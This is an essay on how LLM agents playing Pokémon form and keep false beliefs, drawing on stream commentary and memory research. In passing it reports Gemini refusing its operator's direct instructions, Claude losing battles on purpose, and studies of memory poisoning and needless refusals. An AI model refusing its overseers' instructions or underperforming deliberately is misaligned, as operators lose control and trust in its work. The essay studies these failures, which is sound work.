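An agent that stored everything did worse than one that never learned anything new, though only slightly worse for network attacks. When a model judged the work, the score on health records nearly doubled, but the driving agent did worse than with its original examples. Claude's notes resemble the arrangement with a model as judge, since no one with the right answers checked what it wrote. The researchers simulated the strict check by comparing each result with the known answer. Doing that for a question like which drink a guard wants requires already knowing the game.

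To find out how much harm the errors did, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored solutions with correct ones. Its performance improved at once. For the agents that stored everything or relied on a model's judgement, the gap widened as they did more tasks, because wrong solutions led to more wrong solutions, which the agents then stored.

Both the memory explanation and the continuation explanation predict this result. An agent may copy a bad example because the example is in its context, or because it has no better information about how to do the task. The experiment shows that bad records do harm, but not which explanation is right.

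### Keeping the record as well as the conclusion

An experiment by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) comes closer to separating them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* distinguishes between a record of what an agent did and a rule the agent drew from it. In a household task, the record might show an agent trying to heat a tomato it wasn't holding and failing. The rule would be that an agent has to pick something up before heating it. In Pokémon, the screenshots and button presses are the record, and "cleared Mt. Moon" is a conclusion.

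The researchers gave three open models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B) tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments played as text. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. The researchers then tested it on new tasks with its memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and test, agents that kept only records succeeded on 53.5% of the new tasks, compared with 49.0% for agents that kept only rules and 49.3% for agents that kept both.

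An agent with both records and rules did worse than one with records alone in seven of the nine combinations. If lost evidence were the whole problem, adding rules should not have hurt. This is evidence against the memory explanation, but it isn't conclusive. All the agents had the same limited space in their context, so the rules may have displaced records that would have helped more.

The best agents kept the records, wrote fresh rules for a new task when that seemed useful, and then discarded the rules. They averaged 59.9%. The researchers also tested a version that stored the same kind of rules for later use. With stored rules, Llama-4-Scout's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved with a standard method that carries nothing over between tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Both models also scored lower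 in WebShop when they kept the rules.

A conclusion that helps an agent with one task can hurt it later if the agent keeps it. The conclusion may depend on circumstances that don't hold the next time, and the agent can easily lose track of them once it has stored the conclusion as a rule. A guess can mislead the agent in the same way if it is written into a note without its "maybe".

Wang and colleagues also describe how an error could come back after the agent has deleted it. A false rule affects the agent's actions, those actions go into the record, and the agent later infers the same rule from that record. Suppose Claude, playing Pokémon, deleted a note about a gap in the southern wall of Cerulean City, but its context still showed hundreds of turns spent searching that wall. When it next wrote a summary, it could easily infer from the searching that there was something to find.

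The evidence that this happens is weak so far. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it went worse than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they checked, rules descended from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged themselves. But flagged rules and their descendants may simply have come up in harder tasks, and the researchers say their comparison can't establish a cause. They also don't report how many rules were in each group.

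All these agents had an advantage over Claude because they found out whether each practice task had succeeded. Claude could play for days without learning whether a note was true.

### Do models recover from a wrong turn?

Ordinary conversations seem to show a similar problem. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models in simulated conversations where the user's request became clear only over several turns. Across six kinds of task, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received a single, complete request. Most of the drop came from the models becoming less reliable, while their best performance fell less. The researchers conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

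Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants, and they report that their own method considerably reduced the drop.

If models generally have trouble abandoning their early attempts, a model playing Pokémon should have the same trouble with an early guess about a guard. If the problem is mainly a misunderstanding between user and model, the result applies less to the game, where the instruction to beat it is clear from the start. Neither experiment removes the model's earlier text while keeping everything else the same, so they don't isolate the continuation explanation as well as the adding task does.

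During the blackout loop, MrCheeze reported in a comment on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* that viewers were discussing Vending-Bench, a 2025 test of long-term coherence by Backlund and Petersson. MrCheeze said the test suggested that agents often fall into "meltdown" loops and can't get out, and put Claude's chances of questioning its own belief at "basically zero". Claude did leave the loop, but apparently with help from its critic, so MrCheeze may have been right that the player would not have done it alone.

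### Does training reward a confident guess?

None of these experiments explains why a model would write down a guess as a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason by comparing a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. The student scores best by always guessing. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

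"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair software, so the problem isn't limited to trivia. If developers train models to do well on such tests, the models learn to guess. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

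Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model that has probability p of being right can expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, and zero from saying that it doesn't know. Answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

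The same calculation applies to a note in Pokémon. Suppose, for illustration, that stating something as a fact saves an hour if it is true and wastes nine hours if it is false. The player should then leave out the "maybe" only if it is more than 90% sure. Gemini would have needed to be very sure about the Tea before adding it to its list of goals without marking it as uncertain.

But the argument applies only partly to games. A player can't leave the answer blank, because it has to press some button, and guessing is often the quickest way to learn something. Offering the guard a lemonade, for example, is a good guess. The player mainly needs to be careful about what it writes down afterwards. The argument is also about how models answer single questions, so it doesn't cover what happens when a model rereads its answer a thousand turns later. It can help explain why Gemini might have written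 "Find the Tea" with no sign of doubt, but not why Gemini kept looking for many hours.

The paper's other main argument applies even less well to the Tea. Kalai and colleagues show that in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, it can't reliably learn arbitrary facts that it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The Tea isn't such an obscure fact, and Gemini recalled it correctly but applied it to the wrong version of the game.

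The paper contains no experiment with agents or stored notes. A direct test would be to penalize a player for false notes, through training or instructions, and check whether it hedges more and spends less time on goals that don't exist.

### Inhuman patience

The memory explanation doesn't easily account for Claude's repeated attempts to get through the eastern barrier, which MrCheeze attributed to a lack of impatience. Claude had correctly written in its notes that there was no way through, but it ignored them. The attempts also don't fit well as an example of trusting earlier text too much, because Claude would have done better to trust its notes more.

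MrCheeze also observed that Claude was drawn to places its notes mentioned often, which fits the continuation explanation better. If each mention of the barrier makes the next plan more likely to be about it, Claude will keep returning there whether or not it can get impatient.

There are also more mundane possibilities. Claude loaded and unloaded its files, so the note may not have been in its context every time, and MrCheeze doesn't say which notes were loaded. Claude also saw the screen so poorly that a solid wall could look like an opening on a later visit.

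Patience is hard to separate from memory, because models rarely note how long a search has taken. The viewer who compared Claude to a person with amnesia said it probably can't remember enough to get bored. But Opus 4.5 gave up on Erika's gym after about 8,000 turns, so its patience had some limit, though nobody knows what set it.

Eva Lu, another commenter, thought that impatience can teach children to step back and reconsider a goal, for example when they get upset because their Pokémon are too weak and they keep losing. Lu suspected that Claude had no training data for this skill but thought researchers might solve the problem within a year.

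### Would a child do better?

In March 2025, Julian Bradshaw wrote in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* that Claude was doing worse than a six-year-old would. Sam Marks objected in the comments that people also get stuck on trivial obstacles. As a child, he couldn't get out of the game's opening house, and he pointed out that many other players had the same trouble.

Bradshaw agreed that the game can be confusing but said people are much better at getting unstuck. They try new things, follow more consistent strategies and learn more from their mistakes. He finished Pokémon Red as a child, in about the 26 hours he gives as the average.

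Marks wasn't convinced. He wrote that at seven he had an "additional tool", which was to get frustrated and cry until his mother helped (he says he was exaggerating for effect). Claude couldn't do that. Marks thought a real six-year-old playing on a livestream might well get stuck, forget the plan and complain that the game was broken, all of which Claude did.

Other commenters weakened the evidence on both sides. One pointed out that the 26 hours come from people who finished the game and reported their times on a website for keen players, which leaves out everyone who gave up. Bradshaw accepted this but thought Claude's extensive knowledge of Pokémon and its commitment to finishing partly offset the problem. Another commenter had played a Japanese copy at about age six without knowing Japanese, got stuck at a character blocking a bridge, and stopped playing until an English version came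 out. Someone else noted that Pokémon is made for children and doubted that a lack of outside help kept Claude in Mt. Moon for so long.

Marks later said he would have had little to complain about if Bradshaw had written "nine-year-old". He suggested judging memory, vision and the ability to manage one's own plans separately. He guessed that Claude might be as good as a person at managing its plans, but that its memory, especially for what it had seen, was worse than a six-year-old's.

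Marks is right that children get stuck too. Bradshaw's claim that they recover better is plausible. The commenter who had played as a child without knowing English supports it, saying that a person starts to think after failing the same way about five times. But these are adults' memories of childhood games, and people who gave up as children have less to recount. One commenter wanted a livestream of a six-year-old playing without help, for comparison, but nobody in the discussion had such a recording.

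The disagreement is partly about which explanation is right. If Marks is right about memory, a Claude that could remember its searches might recover as well as a child does. But better memory alone wouldn't be enough if Bradshaw is right that people learn more from their mistakes.

### What the experiments leave tied

The adding task separates the continuation explanation from the memory explanation, because the models made more errors after a bad history even though nothing was missing. The comparison between stored records and stored rules points the same way, but is weaker evidence. In an actual Pokémon run, the harness deletes the evidence and keeps the model's conclusion in a single step, so a model that keeps believing the conclusion could be doing so for either reason.

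An experimenter could use a saved position from a real run to test whether the main problem is lost memory or too much trust in written notes. Some copies of the model would get the false note "cleared Mt. Moon" together with the old screenshots that contradict it, and others would get only the note. If the copies with the screenshots corrected the note, the main problem would be lost memory, but if they kept believing it, the main problem would be too much trust in the note.

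It is also unclear whether models trust their own writing more than anyone else's. In the adding task, the researchers made up wrong answers and presented them as the model's own, and these errors affected the model even though it hadn't written them. None of these experiments compares a false note in the model's files with the same sentence from a user or a game character, so models could trust any confident statement in the context just as much.

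Patience is the least tested of the four explanations. None of the experiments varies how many times the model believes it has failed at the same thing. This would be easy to test at the eastern barrier by changing the number of failed attempts in Claude's notes from one to fifty and counting how often Claude tries again.

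## What removes a false belief

The game itself corrects some false beliefs, as when Claude tried to enter what it thought was a Pokémon Center, but nothing in Pokémon Blue shows that the Tea doesn't exist. The people running the streams tried critics, automatic maps, new memory systems, direct instructions and starting again. Viewers proposed other remedies that nobody appears to have tried, and researchers have tested some promising remedies outside Pokémon.

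### Critics

Claude's critic at first supported the blackout strategy and later helped end it. Mills reports that the critic "strongly reinforced" the belief that Claude had beaten Mt. Moon and could go straight to Cerulean City. Days later, brambleboy, a viewer commenting on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, credited the same critic with detecting that Claude was stuck in a loop, after which Claude went back through the cave.

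Both reports make sense given what the critic could read. Whether Claude had crossed the mountain depended on turns that the harness had probably deleted by then, and the list of achieved goals still contained "cleared Mt. Moon". The loop, however, was visible in the text, because Claude kept describing the same plan. A critic can notice repetition without knowing anything about the mountain, and advice to try something else is useful whatever belief is causing the loop. brambleboy also thought the critic had specific instructions to stop loops. (The comment doesn't quote the critic, and Claude had come close to the exit before, so luck may have helped too.)

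A critic that reads the same text as the player and learned from the same training data will tend to reach the same conclusions, so its agreement is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic endorses "cleared Mt. Moon" 90% of the time when it is true and 85% of the time when it is false, because it reads the same entry either way. Its endorsement should then raise the player's confidence from 95% to only about 95.3%. If the player wrongly treats the critic as an independent check that would endorse a false statement only 10% of the time, the player's confidence rises to 99.4%.

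Gemini's critic comments once every 25 turns, which adds only 4% to the number of calls to the model, although each comment requires reading the whole context. A wrong comment can waste far more compute than the call itself uses if it sends the player after something that doesn't exist, and Google counts the critic among the sources of Gemini's fixations.

### Maps and counters

The map in Zhang's harness, which Gemini could read but not edit, would have contradicted several of Claude's false beliefs. It labelled trees that Cut removes, such as the one Opus 4.5 overlooked outside Erika's gym. It would also have shown no gap in the southern wall of Cerulean City.

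The map's visit counts also show roughly how long a search has taken, which models' notes usually leave out. If the player has visited the tiles along a wall hundreds of times without getting through, it has a good reason to look elsewhere.

Claude's harness printed other facts from the game's memory beside each screenshot. *Claude Plays Pokemon* lists the player's exact location, badges, money and items among these facts. A model that wrongly thinks it has beaten a gym can learn otherwise from the list of badges. The location helped less in the blackout loop, because "Route 4" was correct on both sides of the mountain. The coordinates would have differed, but to use them Claude needed to know which ones belonged to which side. Models also sometimes reject correct data, as Claude did in Cerulean City.

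None of these records shows what a character wants. The item list in Blue would correctly show that Gemini had no Tea, but so would the list of a FireRed player who hadn't found it yet. Even a complete map couldn't show whether the game contains Tea, because characters also give out items. The game's memory records some finished errands, and a harness could display them. That might have shown Claude that it still had to help Bill, but a list of unfinished errands would be close to a walkthrough.

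The main drawback of these aids is that somebody has to program them for each game. Cole Wyeth, another commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, objected that a run with such custom support is weak evidence of Claude's intelligence. Letting the model label the map itself takes less work, though *Research Notes* found only "immediate but marginal benefits".

A map can also help by showing the player where it hasn't been. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), which tests agents that try to improve as they play, gives an example from Pokémon Brown. The agent knows Pokémon Red well enough to name its next destination from memory, but in Brown it needs the map to show that the first town has an unexplored exit. The same kind of reminder could help a player fixated on one wall. But this agent updates its map by looking for changes of location in the recorded images, so the map's accuracy depends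 partly on how well the agent reads them.

### Rewriting and deleting notes

Claude could correct or delete its own notes, but in Mt. Moon it relied on a false belief when choosing which ones to delete. *GameBoyWorlds* describes a more orderly procedure, in which the agent keeps a temporary notepad, adds to it after each stretch of play, and rewrites it when parts are out of date. When the agent has finished the goals the notepad was for, it rereads the notepad, moves any facts that will matter later into permanent memory, and clears the rest. A wrong guess about a staircase would disappear with the other notes unless the agent moved it to permanent memory.

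But the procedure relies on the agent knowing when it has reached a goal. If Claude had used it in Mt. Moon, the false belief would have triggered the final reading, and Claude would have seen the route through the cave as no longer necessary.

Karten and colleagues automate the upkeep in their system, Continual Harness. At regular intervals, the same model takes on a second role, called the refiner, and checks the recent record of play for loops, stalled goals and missed chances to explore. It then edits the instructions, helper agents, reusable routines and memory. It fills gaps in the memory, updates stale entries and lowers the importance of entries about areas that the player has left. If the player hasn't actually left, this does less damage than deleting the entries would.

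The researchers compared this system with a bare harness with no stored memory in Pokémon Emerald. With Gemini 3 Pro, the self-editing harness reached all 31 milestones at a median cost of $130, while the bare harness reached 98% of them for $215. The much weaker Flash-Lite reached 20% of the milestones with the bare harness and only 3–13% with the self-editing versions, possibly because a model that plays badly also edits badly. These results measure game progress under all the edits combined, so they don't show how many false notes the refiner removed.

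Another way to make notes correctable is to save the screenshots they were based on. *on getting unstuck* mentions a tool for saving screenshots among the aids Claude had when it finally beat Pokémon Red, but also credits better models. A saved screenshot would let Claude check an old claim about a building, though it would help less if Claude misread the picture the same way again.

### Human help and resets

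People who know Pokémon can often see immediately that a plan makes no sense. A friend of Julian Bradshaw, quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, guessed that Claude would be ten times further through the game if a person gave it guidance about once an hour. Nobody appears to have tried this on the stream. A 140-hour run would need about 140 checks, which would take less than five hours in total at two minutes each, though the person would have to be available day and night.

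On Gemini's stream, Zhang intervened less regularly and not always to correct a belief. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that he limited escape items. That limit could keep Gemini in a cave without changing its reasons for trying to leave. A person's correction is also only more text in the context, and the model may not follow it. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Gemini refused Zhang's direct instructions in the Rocket Hideout.

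A reset is more reliable because it removes all stored text. The reset that ended Claude's first full run also erased the progress from roughly 140 hours of play, including Claude's badges and any correct notes it still had.

Even a reset can't remove a mistake that comes from training. Gemini started its second run with no old summaries or goals, but it could have recalled the Tea from training again. This is one reason for the instruction to play as a newcomer. A reset also doesn't prevent new mistakes. Claude started its next run with a new memory system and invented the blackout strategy. Mills considers this evidence that extra software around a model is as likely to preserve its errors as to catch them, and that the real solution is a better model.

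A less drastic option would be to erase the notes but keep the saved game. Claude would still have been in Cerulean City with its badges and Pokémon, but without the false account of its progress. It would also have lost every correct note, and it might have gone back to the same wall because it still wouldn't have known about Bill. None of the published accounts describes anyone trying this.

### Asking without the notes

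Several commenters suggested getting a second opinion from a copy of Claude that hadn't read the accumulated notes. One reader of Mills proposed giving the copy a goal and a plan, with as little other context as possible, and asking whether the plan sounded good. The reader expected Claude's general knowledge of Pokémon to resolve loops easily. Dana, commenting on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, thought that a Claude with a clean context could recognise a loop from a summary of its recent steps. Neither commenter reported testing the idea.

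If the player worded the question as "I have cleared Mt. Moon and need the path to Cerulean City", it would pass its false belief on to the copy. It would be better for the harness to write the question from the game's memory, giving the player's coordinates, badges and recent movements and asking what lies between the player and the city.

A fresh copy also has the same training as the player. It might answer that Mt. Moon lies in the way, but it might also give Route 4 as the road to Cerulean City and suggest following it. It is more likely to repeat the mistake about the Tea, because that mistake came from what Gemini learned about the games in training.

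The same reader argued that most hallucinations wouldn't survive a majority vote unless the whole context was contaminated. Suppose five copies of the model vote independently on which drink the guard wants. If each has a 70% chance of remembering the right game, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one copy. Voting therefore removes occasional mistakes but makes common ones more frequent. In practice, the votes wouldn't be fully independent, since all five copies learned from the same guides. The reader conceded that the method would work much less well for complex questions and obscure games.

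Other commenters wanted to give Claude web search. A guide to Blue would correct Gemini's belief about the Tea, but a guide to FireRed wouldn't. One commenter doubted that search would have got Claude out of Mt. Moon any faster, and thought Claude might get lost in even more irrelevant information.

### When written beliefs helped

An earlier experiment makes the trouble with Claude's notes rather surprising. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) had teams of three GPT-4 agents defuse bombs in a text game. Each team had to find five bombs in five connected rooms and apply coloured wire cutters in the right order. Each agent saw only its own room and remembered only the rules and the previous two rounds. In one version, the agents also kept a written description of their beliefs, which they updated after each observation.

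| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with written beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds to defuse all bombs | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Valid actions | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct answers about the agent's own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |

The share of invalid actions fell from 28.2% to 13.9%, and the teams finished 2.3 times as fast. A planning program with complete information needed six rounds. The researchers ran each version only three times, so the exact percentages may not mean much, but the difference in speed is large.

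The drop in invalid actions is only indirect evidence about false beliefs. An action was invalid if it broke the rules, such as moving to a room that wasn't connected. The paper describes hallucinations separately, such as looking for a bomb that the team had already defused or stating a bomb's colours without inspecting it, and an agent could do either without breaking a rule. The answers about the agents' own knowledge also improved, and these are closer to what matters in Pokémon.

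Written beliefs worked well in this game partly because the agents could check them. An agent learned a bomb's colours by inspecting it, and the description could list them as "unknown" until then. The game also displayed messages that explained mistakes, such as "There is no bomb in the current location". Pokémon has no message telling a player that an item belongs to another version. The bomb game also lasted at most 30 rounds, which left little time for a guess to pass through one summary after another.

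The comparison was also with agents that forgot almost everything after two rounds. Written beliefs helped Claude too, because it couldn't have played for days without its notes. The harm came from the few notes that were wrong about something important. Even in the bomb game, Li and colleagues saw false information spread when an agent announced that it was moving to a room it couldn't reach.

### Keeping the doubt in the note

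More recent experiments test what happens when a memory preserves the uncertainty of a claim. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five models decide whether to grant people access to a computer system. The memory incorrectly listed a user called Alice as an administrator, when she was only a viewer. The models could grant a request, deny it or pass it to someone else.

When the memory stated "Alice's clearance is admin" as a fact, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests, the highest rate possible with that mix of requests. Attributing the claim to a user made almost no difference, except with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate fell to 47%. When the memory said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, neither Claude model wrongly granted any requests, and the other three models wrongly granted between 24% and 40%. "Reportedly" hardly helped, as four of the five models treated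 it exactly like a plain statement.

Adding a warning to a confident statement was less reliable than changing the statement. In a related test, Kwon marked the clearance as unverified. The last column below shows how often the models refused to decide when the marked clearance was correct.

| Model | Wrong grants, stated as fact | Wrong grants, marked unverified | Needless refusals to decide, marked unverified |
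|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The models that heeded the warning also tended to stop trusting correct information. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory eliminated wrong grants, but the models then refused to decide any request, even when the memory was right. A Pokémon player can't pass the decision to someone else, so it would have to test the doubtful claim or choose another plan.

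In Kwon's experiment, a second source solved this problem. Kwon gave three of the models a reliable directory of everyone's clearance, and they made no wrong grants and no needless refusals. A map taken from the game's memory could be used in the same way to check claims about walls. Pokémon Blue has no such source for what the guard wants, so a model would have to test its belief by offering him a drink.

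Two commercial memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, often created false confidence by rewriting tentative remarks as facts. Kwon then told the rewriting model to preserve any doubt. On second-hand claims, this reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%, while confident and correct statements stayed usable. The same instruction would be easy to add when Gemini or Claude writes a summary, but it would help only if the original text expressed doubt, which Claude's entry about Mt. Moon apparently didn't.

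A stored belief can become false without anyone planting a false claim. In one set of conversations, Alice had lost her role as an administrator, but the change never reached the memory. The model wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both tools updated the record and the model made no wrong grants. These were small, constructed scenarios, so the percentages can't be applied to Pokémon.

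### Keeping the source and the reasons

Recording a claim's source is less useful if models ignore the source when they read the claim. Some newer designs therefore apply a fixed rule based on the source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory that stores probabilities and sets the agent's trust in each record to the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content, so confident wording can't raise trust above the source's score. In a test where an attacker flooded the memory with false records, the attack succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 100% against simpler systems.

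False statements accumulated in Pokémon even without an attacker. Claude's note about the Pokémon Center stated the same misreading four times. Such a rule would give all four copies the low trust due to something Claude thought it saw. This works only if summaries and copies inherit the original record's limit, which the same paper found its defence required. Otherwise, a guess could be included in a summary and then look like a new, more reliable fact.

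*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a memory system that has to give each answer with the records that support it and a confidence between 0 and 1. If it lacks support for an answer, it doesn't give one. Such a system could have told Claude that it had crossed Mt. Moon only if it had a record of Claude leaving by the far exit. Citations protect less well against a misread screen, because the supporting record may contain the same misreading.

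A source can also be right at first and go out of date. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has agents write down what each conclusion depends on, so that they can recheck it when any of that changes. This was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer checks in the main test. The agents were using software tools, not playing games, but the method also fits Claude's note "cleared Mt. Moon", which depended on Claude having woken up east of the mountain. If the note had included that, a single walk from the Pokémon Center to Route 3 could have led Claude to question both statements. The method works only as far as the agent records its reasons, and none of the published excerpts from Claude's notes explains why it thought it had woken up east of the mountain.

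## Whether stronger models hold fewer false beliefs

Hershey told Engadget in spring 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "spends less time stuck on assumptions" than earlier models. He had been trying Claude models on the game since mid-2024, when leaving the player's house and finding Professor Oak was a big deal. He was describing how long false beliefs last, and he didn't say whether Claude 3.7 formed fewer of them.

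Mills watched the same model lose battles on purpose and concluded that Claude would work the game out for itself only when the model improved. He conceded that enough extra software could get Claude through the game, since a developer could list every button to press.

A newer model could lose less time to false beliefs by forming fewer of them, by dropping each one sooner, or by getting more useful work done in the meantime. Roughly:

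turns lost = number of false beliefs × average turns each one lasts × share of those turns wasted

Suppose a model forms ten false beliefs, each lasting 1,000 turns and wasting 80% of them, so that it loses 8,000 turns. It would lose only 4,000 if it formed five such beliefs, dropped each after 500 turns, or wasted 40% of the time. A faster run therefore can't show which of these has improved. It does limit how many turns could have been lost, because a model that finishes in 30,000 turns can't have lost more than 30,000 to false beliefs.

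### Claude Opus 4.5

The next four Claude models on the stream, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, reached the familiar obstacles faster than Claude 3.7 but got no further in the story. They stopped at Erika's gym or in the Team Rocket Hideout. If Mills was right that a better model would solve the problem, these four had not improved enough.

Opus 4.5 got past both places in late 2025. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 turns, while Claude 3.7 had needed 68 hours. It then spent just over 50,000 turns in Silph Co., an office tower with many floors, after taking 29,000 turns to get there from the start of the game.

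To get through Silph Co., the player needs the Card Key, which lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. According to a viewer who followed the run, Opus 4.5 was convinced that items on the ground were worthless, a belief the viewer had not seen in any other Claude model. It also kept missing these items, even though the harness marked each one with a small text label. It rarely saw the Card Key, and when it did, it often dismissed the item as an unimportant character.

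The Card Key was a real item that Opus 4.5 was right to look for, not a hallucinated objective like the Tea. But Opus 4.5 searched the building for weeks without finding it because it had ruled out things lying on the floor. It then picked up the key on one trip, and viewers couldn't tell why.

Opus 4.5 may not have revised its belief about items even then. In the Safari Zone, the next big obstacle, it collected the field move Surf but left the Gold Teeth on the ground nearby. The player trades these for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. Opus 4.5 had mentioned Strength earlier, but it may also have overlooked the teeth. When it later needed Strength, it followed its stored notes back and got the move quickly.

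The mansion on Cinnabar Island took even longer, at 112,000 turns. Switches there open some barriers and close others, and Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which switch did what. It kept making mistakes and writing them down. One viewer calls this a multi-month saga, though at the run's usual pace of about 160 turns an hour, 112,000 turns would take about 29 days of continuous play. The same viewer thought Opus 4.5 found the key it needed more or less by chance.

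These delays are surprising because viewers agreed that Opus 4.5 was much better than its predecessors at noticing loops. It may have noticed them only when the repeated events were within its context window. A model that walks around the same cave every few hundred turns still has its earlier laps in context, while a model that rechecks a tower over several days has only its notes. If this is right, better models would get rid of short loops first.

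Opus 4.5 also used its notes much more reliably. With Claude 3.7, viewers used to speculate each time about whether it would read its notes. If Opus 4.5 wrote down how to do something, it could do it again. But this reliability also made wrong notes more dangerous, because a model that ignores half its notes will ignore some of the false ones too. Each false note could therefore do more harm as the model improves, even while the run as a whole gets faster.

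### Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 about two weeks after Opus 4.5 had entered Victory Road, and the run restarted. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 turns. Opus 4.5 had spent more than five times as many in Silph Co. and the mansion alone, so any false beliefs Opus 4.6 held in those buildings delayed it far less.

Hu quotes a comparison Anthropic published of how its models keep notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had accumulated 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into directories, three badges, and a file of lessons from its failures. Tidier files are easier to correct, but Anthropic chose this example, and it doesn't show how many of the statements in the files were true.

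During its months in Victory Road, Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, because it couldn't reliably recognise the switch. When later puzzles had more tiles to try, it began to doubt that there was a switch at all. There was one, so it would have done better to keep its original belief.

A regular viewer recalls that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like, and that the note helped with the puzzles that followed. It then deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. Claude 3.7 had also deleted its notes on Mt. Moon a year earlier, but it did so because of a false belief, whereas Opus 4.6 seems to have simply tidied too much.

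### Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. It could see the switches in Victory Road, and it had worked out what triggers a trainer battle, so it avoided the trainers on screen. Viewers thought it was much less likely than Opus 4.5 to see what it was looking for when it wasn't there.

The stronger model still made the older kind of mistake. In Silph Co. it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out how to use the Card Key. It tried pressing A on the conveyor belt anyway, gave up, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back. In one Victory Road puzzle it knew from its notes and saved pictures that a switch was to the left, but it took nearly a day to realise it should keep pushing the boulder left.

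Leaving a problem and returning to it later had helped Opus 4.5 with the tree outside Erika's gym. Opus 4.7 did this more often, but it didn't always help. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get Flash, the move that lights the cave up. A human player needs Flash there, but Claude's harness already marked the walkable tiles. Opus 4.7 also travelled back and forth between dungeons it could have finished one at a time.

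Viewers disagreed about whether it was less stubborn than Opus 4.6. One thought it changed tactics more readily when it seemed stuck. Another thought it broke out of loops faster than Opus 4.5 but was perhaps slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6, though this viewer wasn't sure the stubbornness was a fault. Nobody measured how long it or Opus 4.6 stayed with a failed plan.

### What the new harness hides

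Hershey changed the harness for Opus 4.7, and it had already changed several times before that.

| Change | In place by | Possible effect on false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow tiles carry the same label as obstacles, and the harness waits for the player to stop sliding before it takes a screenshot | Opus 4.5 | Fewer misreadings in the Team Rocket Hideout |
| No critic, fewer visual hints, less general advice | Opus 4.7 | Fewer corrections, but also no critic to repeat an error |
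| No limits on memory files | Opus 4.7 | More freedom to correct notes and to spoil them |
| A tool for zooming in on part of the screen | Opus 4.7 | Fewer misread objects |
| A tool for saving screenshots | Opus 4.7 | A picture to check an old claim against |
| Longer button sequences in one turn | Opus 4.7 | Fewer turns, so fewer summaries in which to lose a fact |

Opus 4.7's longer button sequences make turn counts from this run hard to compare with those from earlier runs. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though it used fewer turns. The longer sequences also let Opus 4.7 get out of a random battle in fewer steps, which left more room in its context for the puzzle it was working on.

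Opus 4.7 was also lucky that it never had a Pokémon that knew Dig. None of its team could learn the move, and it later threw away the item that teaches it. Earlier Claude models used Dig to leave a cave when they were confused, and lost their progress each time. A viewer thought Dig would have wasted time in Victory Road without ending the run, since Opus 4.7 had good notes on the puzzles and could solve them again.

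Opus 4.7's victory doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would have failed with the same tools. Nobody appears to have run the older models in the newer harness, which would be slow and expensive. But Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, and that improvement came from the model rather than the harness. The harness also no longer included a critic, so a critic can't have gotten Opus 4.7 out of its loops.

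### Gemini 3 Pro on Pokémon Crystal

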